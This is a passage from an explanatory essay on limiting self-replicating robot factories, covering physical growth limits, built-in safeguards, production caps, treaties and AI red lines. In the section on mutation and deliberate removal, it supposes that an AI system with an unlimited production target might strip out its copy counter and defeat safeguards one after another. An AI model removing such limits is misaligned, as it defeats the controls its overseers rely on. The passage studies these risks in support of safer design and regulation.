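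The formula is more useful for working out when the whole economy would heat the planet. Waste heat from today's energy use adds less than a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases warm the Earth much more, and would amplify any extra heat. After energy use doubles seven times, waste heat alone would add about 1°C, and after nine doublings, about 4°C. These figures apply to energy from nuclear reactors or fuel. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. A solar-powered economy could avoid much of the heat limit, but it would need land for the panels.

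Warming of 4°C would be a disaster for people, but the machines could keep running, because factories can operate in hot places. A system that optimized only for output would be unlikely to slow down.

### England's minimum heat

Physics also sets a minimum on the heat that copying produces. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013), the physicist Jeremy England derived it by comparing how fast something copies itself with how often a copy would spontaneously turn back into its ingredients. If *g* is the rate of copying and *δ* the rate of reversal, then

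entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*).

Entropy is a measure of disorder, and releasing heat increases it. The formula means that something durable has to release more heat than something fragile to copy itself at the same speed. England's 2012 preprint gives the example of a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. It has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest it releases about 10.

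Bacteria are further from the minimum. MIT News reports England's published result that *E. coli* releases about six times as much heat as it has to (the preprint's estimate was under three times). Bacteria could therefore multiply much faster without violating thermodynamics.

The minimum heat that self-replication must release is almost irrelevant to factories. It depends on the logarithm of replication speed, so on England's figures, a bacterium that divided ten times faster would have a minimum only about 6 per cent higher. How hot a factory gets depends on the heat its furnaces and motors waste for ordinary engineering reasons.

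Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that England's formula doesn't link heat to growth and decay in the way people usually assume. Replicators can't both multiply and turn back into their ingredients at fixed rates per copy, because the minimum heat would then rise without limit as the population grew. Real replicators decay into something else, as when a worn-out robot becomes scrap rather than ore and electricity. Building the robot and wearing it out are therefore separate processes, and no universal law connects them. Copying must still release heat, but England's formula gives no useful limit on how fast a factory can copy itself.

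### From exponential growth to an S-curve

As machines use up what they depend on, growth slows. Freitas and Merkle describe this with the logistic equation, which biologists use for animal populations:

d*N*/d*t* = *R* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*).

Here *N* is the number of machines, *R* is their growth rate when nothing is scarce, and *K* is the carrying capacity. When *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Plotted over time, *N* follows an S-shaped curve.

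Suppose the machines start at 1 per cent of carrying capacity and at first double about once a year:

| Year | Exponential growth | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% |
| 13 | 8,192% | 99% |

The two columns are nearly the same for three years. The industry adds the most machines per year when it reaches half of carrying capacity, so anyone judging by yearly output would see it doing better than ever when the number of machines can double only once more.

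In the equation, scarcity slows replication immediately. If the effect is delayed, the number of machines can exceed carrying capacity and then fall, as animal populations do when they overgraze. Carrying capacity can also change. Better solar panels would raise it, and a damaged climate could lower it.

Growth can slow without any general shortage because factories block each other from expanding. Freitas and Merkle cite a calculation for square factories that build their copies next door. The number of factories doubles in each of the first four rounds of copying, but by then some have neighbours on every side, and only those at the edge can keep building. After ten rounds there are 148 factories instead of 1,024. Starting new clusters far apart postpones the problem until the clusters meet.

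### Which limits would stop growth in time

Factory construction and mechanical parts mainly cause delays, each of which could last months or a few years. But money and effort produce more factories and parts, and designers can avoid some scarce parts, for example by fitting grippers instead of fingers. Builders can also easily avoid crowded sites as long as there is land elsewhere.

Chips could hold growth down for many years or be just another delay, depending on whether AI units learn to build chip plants. Until they did, the units would have to wait for existing chipmakers, which can expand only slowly.

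Energy, land and heat would eventually stop growth on Earth, but too late to protect anyone. Epoch AI considers it very hard to produce about 15 million robots in a single year by 2030. Even a stock of that size would have to double roughly 15 times to reach 400 billion, the number the Earth could power along with their factories, and 23 times to reach Forethought's figure of 10¹⁴. An unforeseen shortage might stop growth before it reaches these limits, but it would be unwise to count on one.

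## Limits built into the machines

Designers could also create a shortage on purpose. If every copy of a factory needs a part, a fuel or a set of instructions that the factory can't supply, whoever supplies it can decide how many copies get built. Designers could instead set a fixed limit on how many copies the machines are allowed to make, or leave out the ability to build factories.

### Von Tiesenhausen's control model

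Von Tiesenhausen, who co-wrote NASA's 1980 memorandum on self-replicating systems, considered how to keep control of the factories as they multiplied in *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982). In his design, each factory has an automatic control system that compares the factory's condition with a stored model and corrects any difference. Another system uses stored responses to deal with the surroundings and ignores anything too small to matter. Where the surroundings are especially unpredictable, the designers can add an intelligent system to solve unforeseen problems. This system oversees a group of factories and has no access to the automatic controls.

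A supervising program also limits the growth of the group as a whole. It tracks the number of factories and ends growth when they reach the planned capacity. The first factory carries this program and the master plan but gives its copies only the subordinate programs, so they can work and replicate but can't set the size of the group. If a copying error changes one factory's program, the supervising program reprograms that factory.

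Von Tiesenhausen also suggested that factories could dismantle their copying machinery when they no longer needed it and use the parts for production. This is a stronger limit than an order to stop, because a factory without the machinery can't copy itself even if its control software ignores the order. But he added that the factories could convert part of their production plant back if they needed to grow again, so if the software tried to resume copying, dismantling would only delay it.

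Everything in the model depends on the supervisor. If its capacity figure is wrong, every factory below it follows the wrong figure. Von Tiesenhausen also did not specify how much people would intervene, or at which points.

### From grey goo to the Foresight guidelines

The physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the earliest scientists to raise the danger, according to Freitas and Merkle. In a 1972 lecture he predicted that self-reproducing machines could end economic scarcity, but said that using them unwisely offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

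The worry became widely known through much smaller machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic replicator in a bottle of chemicals that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion replicators, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if the bottle did not run dry long before. The example showed that a replicator is harmless if it needs special ingredients. Drexler also described tougher replicators that could live on the natural world and reduce it to dust, an outcome he called grey goo.

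In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. The institute preferred voluntary controls and left open whether others would be needed. It took as its precedent the American rules for research on recombinant DNA. Jacobstein (2006) notes in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that privately funded biologists kept submitting their plans for review under those rules, though they didn't have to.

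The guidelines' central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, list the recommended safeguards, which include dependence on an artificial fuel or ingredient, instructions broadcast from outside, dates after which a device stops working, and records that make every copy traceable. Dyson thought the guidelines were perhaps a bit too cautious. Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed both Freitas and Merkle, endorsed them in 2000, but Jacobstein writes that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation made them hard for others to accept.

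Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions to direct the work. A device that lacks either depends on somebody outside to supply it, and most proposed safeguards remove one or the other.

### Factories that don't build factories

By 2004 Drexler regretted using the term "grey goo". That year he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. Drexler (2004) summarised the message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*: non-replicating systems are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted from more serious issues.

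In the kind of factory Drexler prefers, specialised machines stay in fixed positions and conveyor belts carry parts between them. The machines join small parts into larger ones until the product is finished. Jacobstein compares a machine removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. The machine can't find its own materials or energy, and it can't build anything else.

This is a convincing reply to the fear of an accident. A robot that makes water pumps doesn't need to be able to live in a forest, and the extra abilities would make it worse at making pumps. But if machines also build the factories, the machines and factories as a group can replicate themselves even though no single factory can.

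In *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, a set of personal notes, Sitaker (2016) suggests using this division as a safeguard. Robots of type A would be able to build only type B, and robots of type B only type A. Either type could produce as many of the other as people want, but the total would grow exponentially only if both had their instructions and materials at the same time. The safeguard therefore lasts only as long as somebody keeps the two types apart. If they can exchange what they build, together they form an ordinary self-replicating factory, like a set of lathes and other machine tools that make one another's parts.

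General-purpose machines weaken the restriction further. A factory that can make almost any mechanical device could also make the equipment for another factory, if someone gave it the plans. Humanoid robots raise the same problem, because a robot that can assemble a water pump, lay a floor and wire a motor could do much of the work of building a plant. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor test of whether a machine is likely to get out of control or be acquired by people who would misuse it. It seems more useful to ask what else a machine would need to copy itself, and how hard that would be to get.

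### A part or fuel from elsewhere

Dependence on imported parts limits most factories' growth by accident, but designers can also use it as a safeguard. Freitas and Merkle call this the vitamin architecture. If the only plant that makes a necessary chip stops shipping it, copying ends when the remaining chips are used up.

The part has to be hard to make, replace and stockpile. Advanced chips are a good choice, at least for now, but a factory could still hoard them, find another supplier or redesign its machines to use simpler chips. Redesigning the machines may be the easiest option, since a robot doesn't always need the best chip.

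Machines that need an artificial fuel use it up as they run, so a factory that can't get more will eventually stop operating, as well as stop copying itself. The Foresight guidelines recommend a fuel that doesn't exist in nature, so that an escaped machine would have nothing to run on. This suits microscopic devices in a sealed tank better than factories on Earth. Factories run mainly on electricity, which solar panels can supply anywhere. A large industry that used artificial fuel would also need its own fuel plants, and if AI units ran those plants, they would be making their own fuel.

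Machines can also be designed so that they can't copy themselves without a person's help. Sitaker proposes requiring someone to carry buckets of finished parts from the robot that makes them to the robot that assembles them, or to install a fuse in each new machine. Copying would stop when the person stopped. This works with machines that can do only a few fixed tasks, but AI units that can replace factory workers can do these jobs themselves. For those units, the manual step would need to include something a machine can't fake, such as a secret code, which would make it a form of outside instruction.

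### Instructions sent from outside

Von Neumann's machine carries its own plans. In the broadcast architecture, a central computer keeps the plans instead and sends the machines one simple command at a time, such as to move an arm. The machines never hold a description of what they are building, and they stop working when the transmissions stop.

Freitas and Merkle trace the idea of sending a replicator its instructions from outside partly to NASA's 1980 study, which noted that people on Earth could send a lunar factory the information it needed to replicate. By 1992 Merkle had reduced the constructors in his own design to what he called "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends instructions to up to ten million ribosomes.

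Designers can combine broadcasting with dependence on outside parts. In one scheme that Freitas and Merkle describe, tiny robot arms on two surfaces build more arms, and their number keeps doubling until the surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, power and control signals from outside, so a stolen arm would be useless without all three.

Cheap memory makes it easier for a machine to work without the broadcast, because a machine that records the commands as they arrive could play them back later. NASA's team allowed 34 gigabytes for a full description of its lunar factory, which would now fit on an ordinary phone. Merkle's constructors have no room for a recording, but an AI unit probably would, since it needs a powerful computer on board just to see and walk. Encrypting the broadcast would stop outsiders from reading it, but the machine could still record the commands, because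 it has to decode them to carry them out.

A machine might also work out the plans by examining itself. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme by the computer scientist Richard Laing in which a machine builds an analyser that moves over its body and reports each component. The machine then uses the report to build a copy. Suthakorn and Chirikjian demonstrated a small version with a transistor circuit made of Lego, which directed a robotic system to build a replica using observations of the original rather than stored instructions.

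Self-inspection gets harder as machines become more complicated. The critic Friedman doubted that sensors could reach the inside of a molecular machine, where most of its structure is. An AI unit can inspect its own design more easily, since it can unscrew a second robot and measure the pieces. But taking a chip apart doesn't reveal how to manufacture it, so a machine can use self-inspection to replace withheld instructions much more easily than a withheld part.

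The transmitter is also a weakness, because anyone who takes control of it can order every machine to keep copying, and the machines have no independent way to reject the order.

### Ten permitted generations

A generation limit needs no outside supplier. Each factory carries a counter of the doublings it has left. When a factory with 10 left builds a copy, both end up with 9, and a factory with none left can't copy. One factory becomes two, then four, and after ten rounds there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, including the original, all with their counters at zero.

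To limit the total number of factories, the counter has to fall in both the parent and the child each time a factory copies itself. Suppose the designers instead limit only the number of generations from the original to ten, and each factory can make one copy per round indefinitely. There are 1,024 factories after ten rounds, but the older ones keep copying, and after 20 rounds there are 616,666. Dick's "Autofac" contains a similar mistake, because each factory has to stay within its own area but nothing limits the number of factories in the network.

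The cap holds only if no copy loses its counter. Reaching 1,024 factories takes 1,023 acts of copying, and each is a chance for something to go wrong. If every act has the same independent chance *p* of producing a factory without a working counter, the chance that at least one appears during *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Generations allowed | Most factories | Error 1 in 10,000 | Error 1 in a million | Error 1 in a billion |
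|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | almost certain | 65% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | almost certain | almost certain | 66% |

A single failure can undo the limit. If one factory loses its counter and passes the loss on, its descendants number 1,024 after ten doublings and over a million after 20, while the number of factories with working counters stays the same. A higher limit is weaker because it permits more factories and gives the counter more chances to fail.

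An expiry date is simpler to copy because it stays the same in every generation. If one factory starts copying itself, the number of factories doubles every year, and all of them have to stop after five years, there will be at most 32. But if improvements cut the doubling time to four months, the same date permits 32,768. A machine could also escape the limit by setting its clock back.

### What engineered microbes show

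The best evidence on these limits comes from bacteria, because biologists have built similar limits into them and measured how often those limits fail. In a typical kill switch, the bacterium carries a gene for a poison, and a chemical in the laboratory keeps the gene turned off. A bacterium that escapes no longer gets the chemical, so it makes the poison and dies.

A mutation that breaks the poison gene saves the cell, and its descendants inherit the broken switch. The switch can also fail before any bacteria escape. If a little poison leaks out during normal growth, cells with a broken switch grow slightly faster than the rest and gradually replace them, so the biologists may end up growing bacteria with no working safeguard.

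American guidelines for this research use a benchmark of fewer than one surviving cell in 100 million. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, did much better by making *E. coli* depend on an artificial nutrient. They redesigned enzymes the bacterium needs to live so that the enzymes work only if they contain an amino acid not found in nature. They found no escapees in their best strains, using tests that could detect about two per trillion cells.

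This design is harder to escape because breaking the altered enzyme kills the cell. A mutation would have to repair the enzyme so that it worked without the artificial amino acid. If several enzymes are altered, the same cell needs several repairs. If two repairs are independent and each occurs in one cell in a million, both occur in about one cell in a trillion. A litre of dense culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria, so one altered enzyme would leave about a million escapees and two would leave about one. The second altered enzyme would add almost no protection if a single mutation could defeat both.

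#### Where the comparison holds

Factories that lose their built-in limit on copying would keep copying after the others stop, so they would make up a growing share of the total even if nobody preferred them. Bacteria that lose such a limit spread for the same reason.

A counter that is separate from the rest of the factory has the same weakness as the bacteria's poison gene, because the factory can copy itself without it. Similarly, in von Neumann's scheme, a machine can still reproduce when the description of an attached product contains an error. Freitas and Merkle report Peter Silcox's warning that a machine that copies itself by inspecting its own parts could pass on an accidental change that had disabled its safeguard. They conclude that designers should spread the controls through many parts of the machine, so that a copy without them doesn't work.

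#### Where it fails

Machines can check their instructions much more exactly than cells can. A factory can calculate a digital fingerprint of its plans and stop building if it doesn't match the original fingerprint. With a standard 256-bit fingerprint, the chance that a random error goes unnoticed is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The Foresight guidelines propose encrypting the plans so that any copying error scrambles them. With suitable encryption, an error that might otherwise have deleted only the counter would leave the factory with no usable plans.

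These checks cover only the plans, so a factory with perfect plans can still build a machine with a faulty counter. The factory would have to test the counter separately, and a fault in the test equipment could affect thousands of copies at once.

Large machines also have far fewer chances to go wrong than bacteria. Freitas and Merkle argue that microscopic replicators might produce offspring up to a million times faster than large ones, which would make them much more likely to undergo a change that helps them spread. A thousand factories may never produce an error that appears once in a trillion copies. For the factories in this example, accidental evolution is a smaller danger than a design fault that all of them share.

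Deliberate removal of the counter is a larger danger than mutation, which can disable it only by chance. An engineer who wants more factories can find and remove it. An AI system with an unlimited production target might do the same, because the counter limits its output. Such a system could defeat several safeguards one after another, in which case multiplying their accidental failure rates would give a very misleading estimate of the risk. Jacobstein acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls.

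### The pressure to remove limits

A company could remove the first safeguard, dependence on an outside part, just to secure its supply. A robot maker that had been through the memory shortage would have a good reason to make its own chips, as lunar industry eventually would under Metzger's plan.

The prospect of faster growth adds to the pressure for full closure. In the earlier example of factories with limited imports, full closure gave about 13 times as many factories after ten years as 96 per cent closure. Investors would probably call the missing 4 per cent a bottleneck. If it was also the main safeguard, engineers would be removing that safeguard as part of their ordinary work, without anyone deciding to make the factories less safe.

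A company that sells self-replicating factories can also have a commercial reason to limit copying, since it loses money if customers can make copies for their neighbours. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypted instructions partly to prevent piracy, and a seller might add a counter and charge for every extra generation. This incentive could make counters and broadcast instructions more durable limits than dependence on outside parts. But the seller would have little reason to refuse a customer who could pay for ten more generations.

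## Production caps set by law or treaty

A production cap is a rule that limits how many units anyone may build, or how much of a necessary input they may use. A government could use one to stop a company that sells self-replicating factories from licensing ten more generations to anyone who pays. Unlike a counter inside the machine, a cap can cover machines whose designers never wanted a limit.

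A cap's effect on growth depends on what it limits. Suppose there are a million robots and their number could double every year. If the law caps the total at ten million, growth ends in the fourth year. If it allows a million new robots a year, growth continues but no longer speeds up, and after ten years there are 11 million robots instead of about a billion. If it limits only the share of output that goes into new factories, the number of robots can still grow exponentially, but more slowly.

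### What a cap could count

Governments could count finished robots by registering each one under a serial number, as they do with cars, but they would first have to define a robot. *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China*, a study for the European Parliament (2026), defines an industrial robot in the usual way, as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, meant for industrial automation. Humanoids generally count as service robots. A cap on industrial robots would therefore miss humanoids, and a cap on all robots would count far more vacuum cleaners than humanoids.

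Makers could lower their count by building one machine with six arms instead of three with two, or by shipping kits for buyers to assemble. A self-replicating factory could also keep the robots it builds, so there would be no sale to record. A strict cap would block replacements as well as growth. A fleet of five million robots that last five years needs a million new ones a year to stay the same size.

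Factories are easier to find than robots, because each one needs land, permits and usually a grid connection. But how much a factory can make depends on how its owner runs it. UBTECH's line in Liuzhou could make about five times its planned output if it ran around the clock. Car makers can convert a plant to a new product in less than a year. A cap on robot factories would have to either include car plants, which would restrict ordinary car production, or leave a large reserve of capacity outside the limit.

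A cap on a necessary part would need fewer inspectors than a cap on the robots themselves. If each humanoid has at least 20 reducers (the gears in its joints), 20 million reducers a year are enough for at most a million humanoids. Memory chips would be even easier to monitor, since three companies make about 90 per cent of the world's DRAM. Robot makers could respond by stockpiling parts before the cap took effect, stripping old machines, designing robots with fewer joints or learning to make the part themselves.

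They could also disguise where parts came from. The European Union's Hydrogen Bank, which funds hydrogen projects, lets them source no more than 25 per cent of their electrolyser stacks from China, and the European Parliament study warns that suppliers could route stacks through other countries. Some parts also have other uses, such as memory in computers and reducers in factory arms, so a regulator would have to track who buys the parts as well as how many the suppliers make.

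Electricity has the same problem on a larger scale, because every industry uses it. Utilities already meter it, but a factory with its own solar panels may not need a utility. Robots use little power, but the mines and factories that supply their materials and parts use far more, and these also supply the rest of the economy.

The last option is to limit the reinvestment share. Tax authorities could measure this from company accounts, if they could trust the prices. Suppose a factory makes 100 robots worth $50,000 each, sells 40 and keeps 60 to build the next factory. Its reinvestment share is 60 per cent, but if it values the 60 at only $20,000 each, the share appears to be 37.5 per cent. Auditors could correct this by looking up the market price, but in a closed production loop the firms set one another's prices. The limit would also be hardest on poor countries, which need to reinvest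 more because they have fewer factories.

### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol* of 1987 set worldwide limits on a group of manufacturing inputs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty's first limit on CFCs, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 2A*, held each country's production and consumption to their 1986 levels. Production could exceed that level by up to 10 per cent, but only for limited purposes such as meeting basic domestic needs. Later timetables cut production and eventually ended it.

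The *Montreal Protocol* limits tonnes of bulk chemicals and excludes chemicals already inside manufactured products, so inspectors did not have to count refrigerators. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90. Recycled chemicals don't count as production, and neither do chemicals that a plant uses up entirely in making others. The same method for robots would count reducers or chips where companies make them, and would not count finished robots.

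Developing countries had ten more years than other countries to phase out CFCs. They also had a separate production baseline, which was their average for 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country could transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined output stayed within their combined limit.

UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the treaty's articles, which require countries to report data and license trade, and restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. Atmospheric measurements provide a separate check on these reports. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Scientists used later measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

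Robots leave no trace in the air comparable to that of CFCs. When CFC production stopped, households kept their refrigerators because chemical companies had developed substitutes. Robot buyers want the work that robots do, and they would lose that if production stopped. Some of the CFC substitutes also caused damage, and the Montreal Protocol now has separate limits for ten groups of chemicals. A treaty limiting reducers, the gear units in robot joints, might also have to expand to cover other kinds of joint as designers switched to them.

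Inspectors would have less time to find a hidden self-replicating factory than a hidden CFC plant, because the factory could double its output every year. A CFC plant's output stays roughly the same unless someone enlarges it.

### China's limits on steel and polysilicon

China has tried limiting both capacity and output in its steel industry, with mixed results. Companies that want to open new steelmaking capacity have to close old capacity in exchange. SteelOrbis, a steel-market news service, reports that the government cancelled an earlier version of this rule in August 2024 because it had let capacity grow somewhat. In October 2025 the industry ministry set a stricter ratio of 1.5 tonnes of old capacity closed for each new tonne.

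Even this ratio can allow output to rise. A company could close idle furnaces with 1.5 million tonnes of capacity and open new ones with a million tonnes of capacity, which it ran at full output. Official capacity would fall by half a million tonnes, but production would rise by a million.

China's steel output fell to 961 million tonnes in 2025. Xiao, in *China crude steel output falls below 1 billion tonnes as controls tighten*, attributes the fall to both the controls and the property slump, so the effect of the controls alone is unclear. According to SteelOrbis' *CISA Çin çelik sektöründe kapasite kontrolünün sıkılaştırılacağı sinyalini verdi*, output fell 4.4 per cent while consumption fell 7.1 per cent, to 829 million tonnes. The gap between them, roughly China's net exports, therefore widened from about 113 million tonnes to 132 million. Even under a national cap on output, the surplus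 sent to other countries can grow if domestic demand falls faster than output.

The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when output fell 3 per cent and consumption fell 3.6 per cent. The Korea Times' *Chinese steel cuts raise hopes for Korean steelmakers* (2026) reports that stocks at major mills reached a three-year high of 16 million tonnes, and that China's steel association urged about 45 mills to match production to orders. Yicai reported in September that, in the same appeal, the association also asked the industry to condemn mills that exceeded their output limits.

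Outsiders have trouble checking the official figures. Analysts questioned the accuracy of China's 2025 steel total, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Such a figure can be compared with the industry's use of raw materials. Metalworking News' *China's steel production to drop to 7-year low* cites a Reuters report that iron ore imports were probably heading for a record in 2025 while steel output fell. That could mean mills were making more steel than they reported, but Reuters gave restocking as one likely reason for the imports. Stockpiles would distort a comparison of robot output with reducer imports in the same way.

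Enforcement depends largely on local officials, whose careers depend on growth, employment and social stability. The European Parliament study finds that local evasion and falling demand helped steel overcapacity return after the first round of cuts. SteelOrbis' *China issues work plan for steel industry* reports that the national plan for 2025–26 sets no concrete target for production cuts.

#### When competition law forbids a cap

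Chinese polysilicon makers tried to limit their own production, cutting output by 29.6 per cent in the first ten months of 2025, according to China Policy's *uneven recovery marks China’s PV industry 'anti-involution' progress*. (Chinese officials use "involution" for competition so fierce that everyone in an industry ends up worse off.) Prices rose by 38.9 per cent between January and November. The six largest producers then planned to raise about $7 billion to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's production.

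In January 2026, China's competition regulator banned polysilicon makers from agreeing on output, capacity, quotas or prices, and from exchanging production data, according to pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026). A voluntary cap among robot makers could meet the same objection, because companies can't keep to a shared limit without telling someone how much they make. A cap set by law would avoid this problem, since companies would report to the government instead of one another.

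In August eight producers signed a more limited pact, promising not to sell below cost, to plan production around demand and to avoid "disorderly" expansion, according to TaiyangNews' *Eight Chinese Polysilicon Makers Agree To Fair Pricing* (2026). Daqo, one of the eight, made 22 per cent more polysilicon that quarter than in the previous one. The pact didn't quickly reduce Daqo's output, but the increase doesn't prove that Daqo broke the pact, because the quarter began five weeks before the signing.

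According to the European Parliament study, China's government can impose direct controls more easily in industries where state firms dominate. In newer industries, where most firms are private, it relies on technical standards and lists of approved companies. A solar manufacturer, for example, must use at least half its capacity to get on the list. Robot makers resemble polysilicon companies more than steel mills in this respect, but the robotics policies that the study describes mostly encourage production. Qualifying firms pay 15 per cent corporate tax instead of 25, and a state-backed fund with robotics among its main beneficiaries is meant to raise a trillion yuan over 20 years.

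### Red lines on self-replication

Two prominent appeals call for limits on self-replication, but both are about AI systems rather than factories. In March 2024, 24 AI scientists and policy experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed one of them, a list of five red lines, at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI systems must not be able to replicate or upgrade themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposed ban also covers an AI system that builds a new one of similar or greater capability.

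The proposed enforcement also concerns software. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the lines. The statement sets no limit on robots, factories or parts.

The rule's wording could still cover some factories. If an AI system ran a plant that built robots and loaded its own software into them, it would be copying itself. But the plant could comply if a person approved each batch and helped install the software. The rule might not apply at all if the robots ran much simpler software than the system in charge. Under either arrangement, the factory could double every year.

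The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It doesn't endorse any particular red line, but one of its examples is a ban on AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This example omits the Beijing statement's requirement for human assistance, so a single approval might cover any number of copies.

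Neither appeal would limit the number of robots or specifically require approval for a factory that builds more factories. The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than 20. Participants in the workshops repeatedly raised six areas of risk. These included loss of control, which could cover self-replication, but physical production wasn't a separate area. When the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, the Secretary-General was still discussing what "any future agreement" should contain, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. At the start of October, governments had less than three months left to meet the campaign's deadline.

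### Rivalry and verification

Countries would give up much more by capping self-replicating factories than by banning a chemical. Binder argues that stopping the growth of these factories would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one American state banned the robots, companies would move to another. If the United States refused them and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both refused, they would have to stop every other country from acquiring the technology, and Binder expects that at least one would accept it.

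The military advantage makes this worse, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. Forethought likewise warns in its note that the leading country could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while the others stood still, it would produce more than all of them combined after about 19 months.

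These arguments are strongest against a cap that binds one country whatever its rivals do. A treaty could instead let every member resume growth if one of them broke the limit. Suppose two countries of equal size accept a cap, and one abandons it and starts doubling every year. If the second follows six months later, the first stays 41 per cent larger while both grow at that rate. That lead is still a reason to cheat, but a much weaker one than a fourfold lead. If they doubled every four months, the same delay would leave the first country 2.8 times as large as the second, so treaty members would need to respond faster.

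A country can respond quickly to another country's treaty violation only if it keeps factories and parts ready, which would also help it break the treaty itself. A cap on output would leave this capacity in place. Removing it through a cap on capacity would slow both cheating and responses to cheating.

Secret cheating is harder than open withdrawal because it has to start small. A country whose hidden industry was 1 per cent the size of its rival's would need between six and seven doublings to catch up. If the industry doubled every year, inspectors would have more than six years to find it, and it would become more visible each year. Satellites could easily spot the huge plants, mines and power stations that large-scale production needs, but inspectors would have to go inside a plant to learn whether it made robots or cars.

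The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, but inspectors can measure what a country declares much more easily than what it hides. The campaign also cites the Mine Ban Treaty as proof that smaller countries can make binding rules without the largest military powers. That approach would work badly for capping robot production, since the countries outside the treaty would have the most factories.

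Suppliers and customers could pressure countries that stayed out. The Beijing scientists proposed giving countries access to world markets only if their rules met global standards, and the Montreal Protocol already restricts trade with non-members. Being cut off would seriously threaten any robot industry today, because robot makers depend on a few companies for memory and other parts. The threat would weaken as closure rose, since a country that could make everything itself would lose little. Binder's claim that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere is more convincing for that later period than for the next few years.

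Countries would also have to agree on how to divide the limit. Dividing it by output in a baseline year, as in the Montreal Protocol, would favour the countries that already produce the most. According to the European Parliament study, China made almost as many industrial robots in 2024 as the whole world installed, so it would get by far the largest share. An equal allowance of one AI unit per 100 people would give India about 14 million units and the United States about 3.4 million, and the United States would be unlikely to accept that.

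### The cost of capping early

The strongest reason not to cap production early is that people need much of what it could provide. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Once it reached the rate he estimates, an automated economy that reinvested half its output could grow tenfold in about five and a half years. Capping growth at 10 per cent a year would extend this to 24 years. Researchers at Forethought expect cheap physical labour to make it possible to relieve hunger and disease, so some people would die during the delay.

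A cap on reinvestment would have a different effect, because output that isn't reinvested in new factories can go to people. In the earlier example of an economy where robots do all the work, output starts at 100 and compounds continuously. If 90 per cent is reinvested, people receive 10 at first and growth is 35 per cent a year. A cap of 50 per cent would raise their consumption to 50 at once but slow growth to 15 per cent a year. People would be better off under the cap for about eight years and worse off after that. By year ten they would receive 224 a year with the cap, compared with 331 without it.

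An early cap might also restrain the wrong industry, because no fully self-replicating factory exists yet. A limit based on today's designs could keep robots out of hospitals and warehouses without limiting the machines that eventually build factories. Legislators could reduce this risk by passing a cap that takes effect only when production reaches a certain size and growth rate. Growth rate alone would be a bad trigger, because humanoid robot output already doubles about every six months even though people still build most of the robots.

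Waiting until the danger is obvious also has a drawback, because the industry can keep growing while governments negotiate a treaty. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework agreement on the ozone layer, in March 1985, and took another two and a half years to agree on the Montreal Protocol's limits. An industry that doubled every year would grow more than fivefold in that time.

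## Off-switches

If a production cap fails or comes too late, people will have to halt machines that are already running. An off-switch is any means of doing this, from a red button on one robot to a radio command sent to a million. Engineers have long known how to build emergency-stop buttons, but nobody has yet had to stop a fleet that can rebuild itself.

### Stopping one machine

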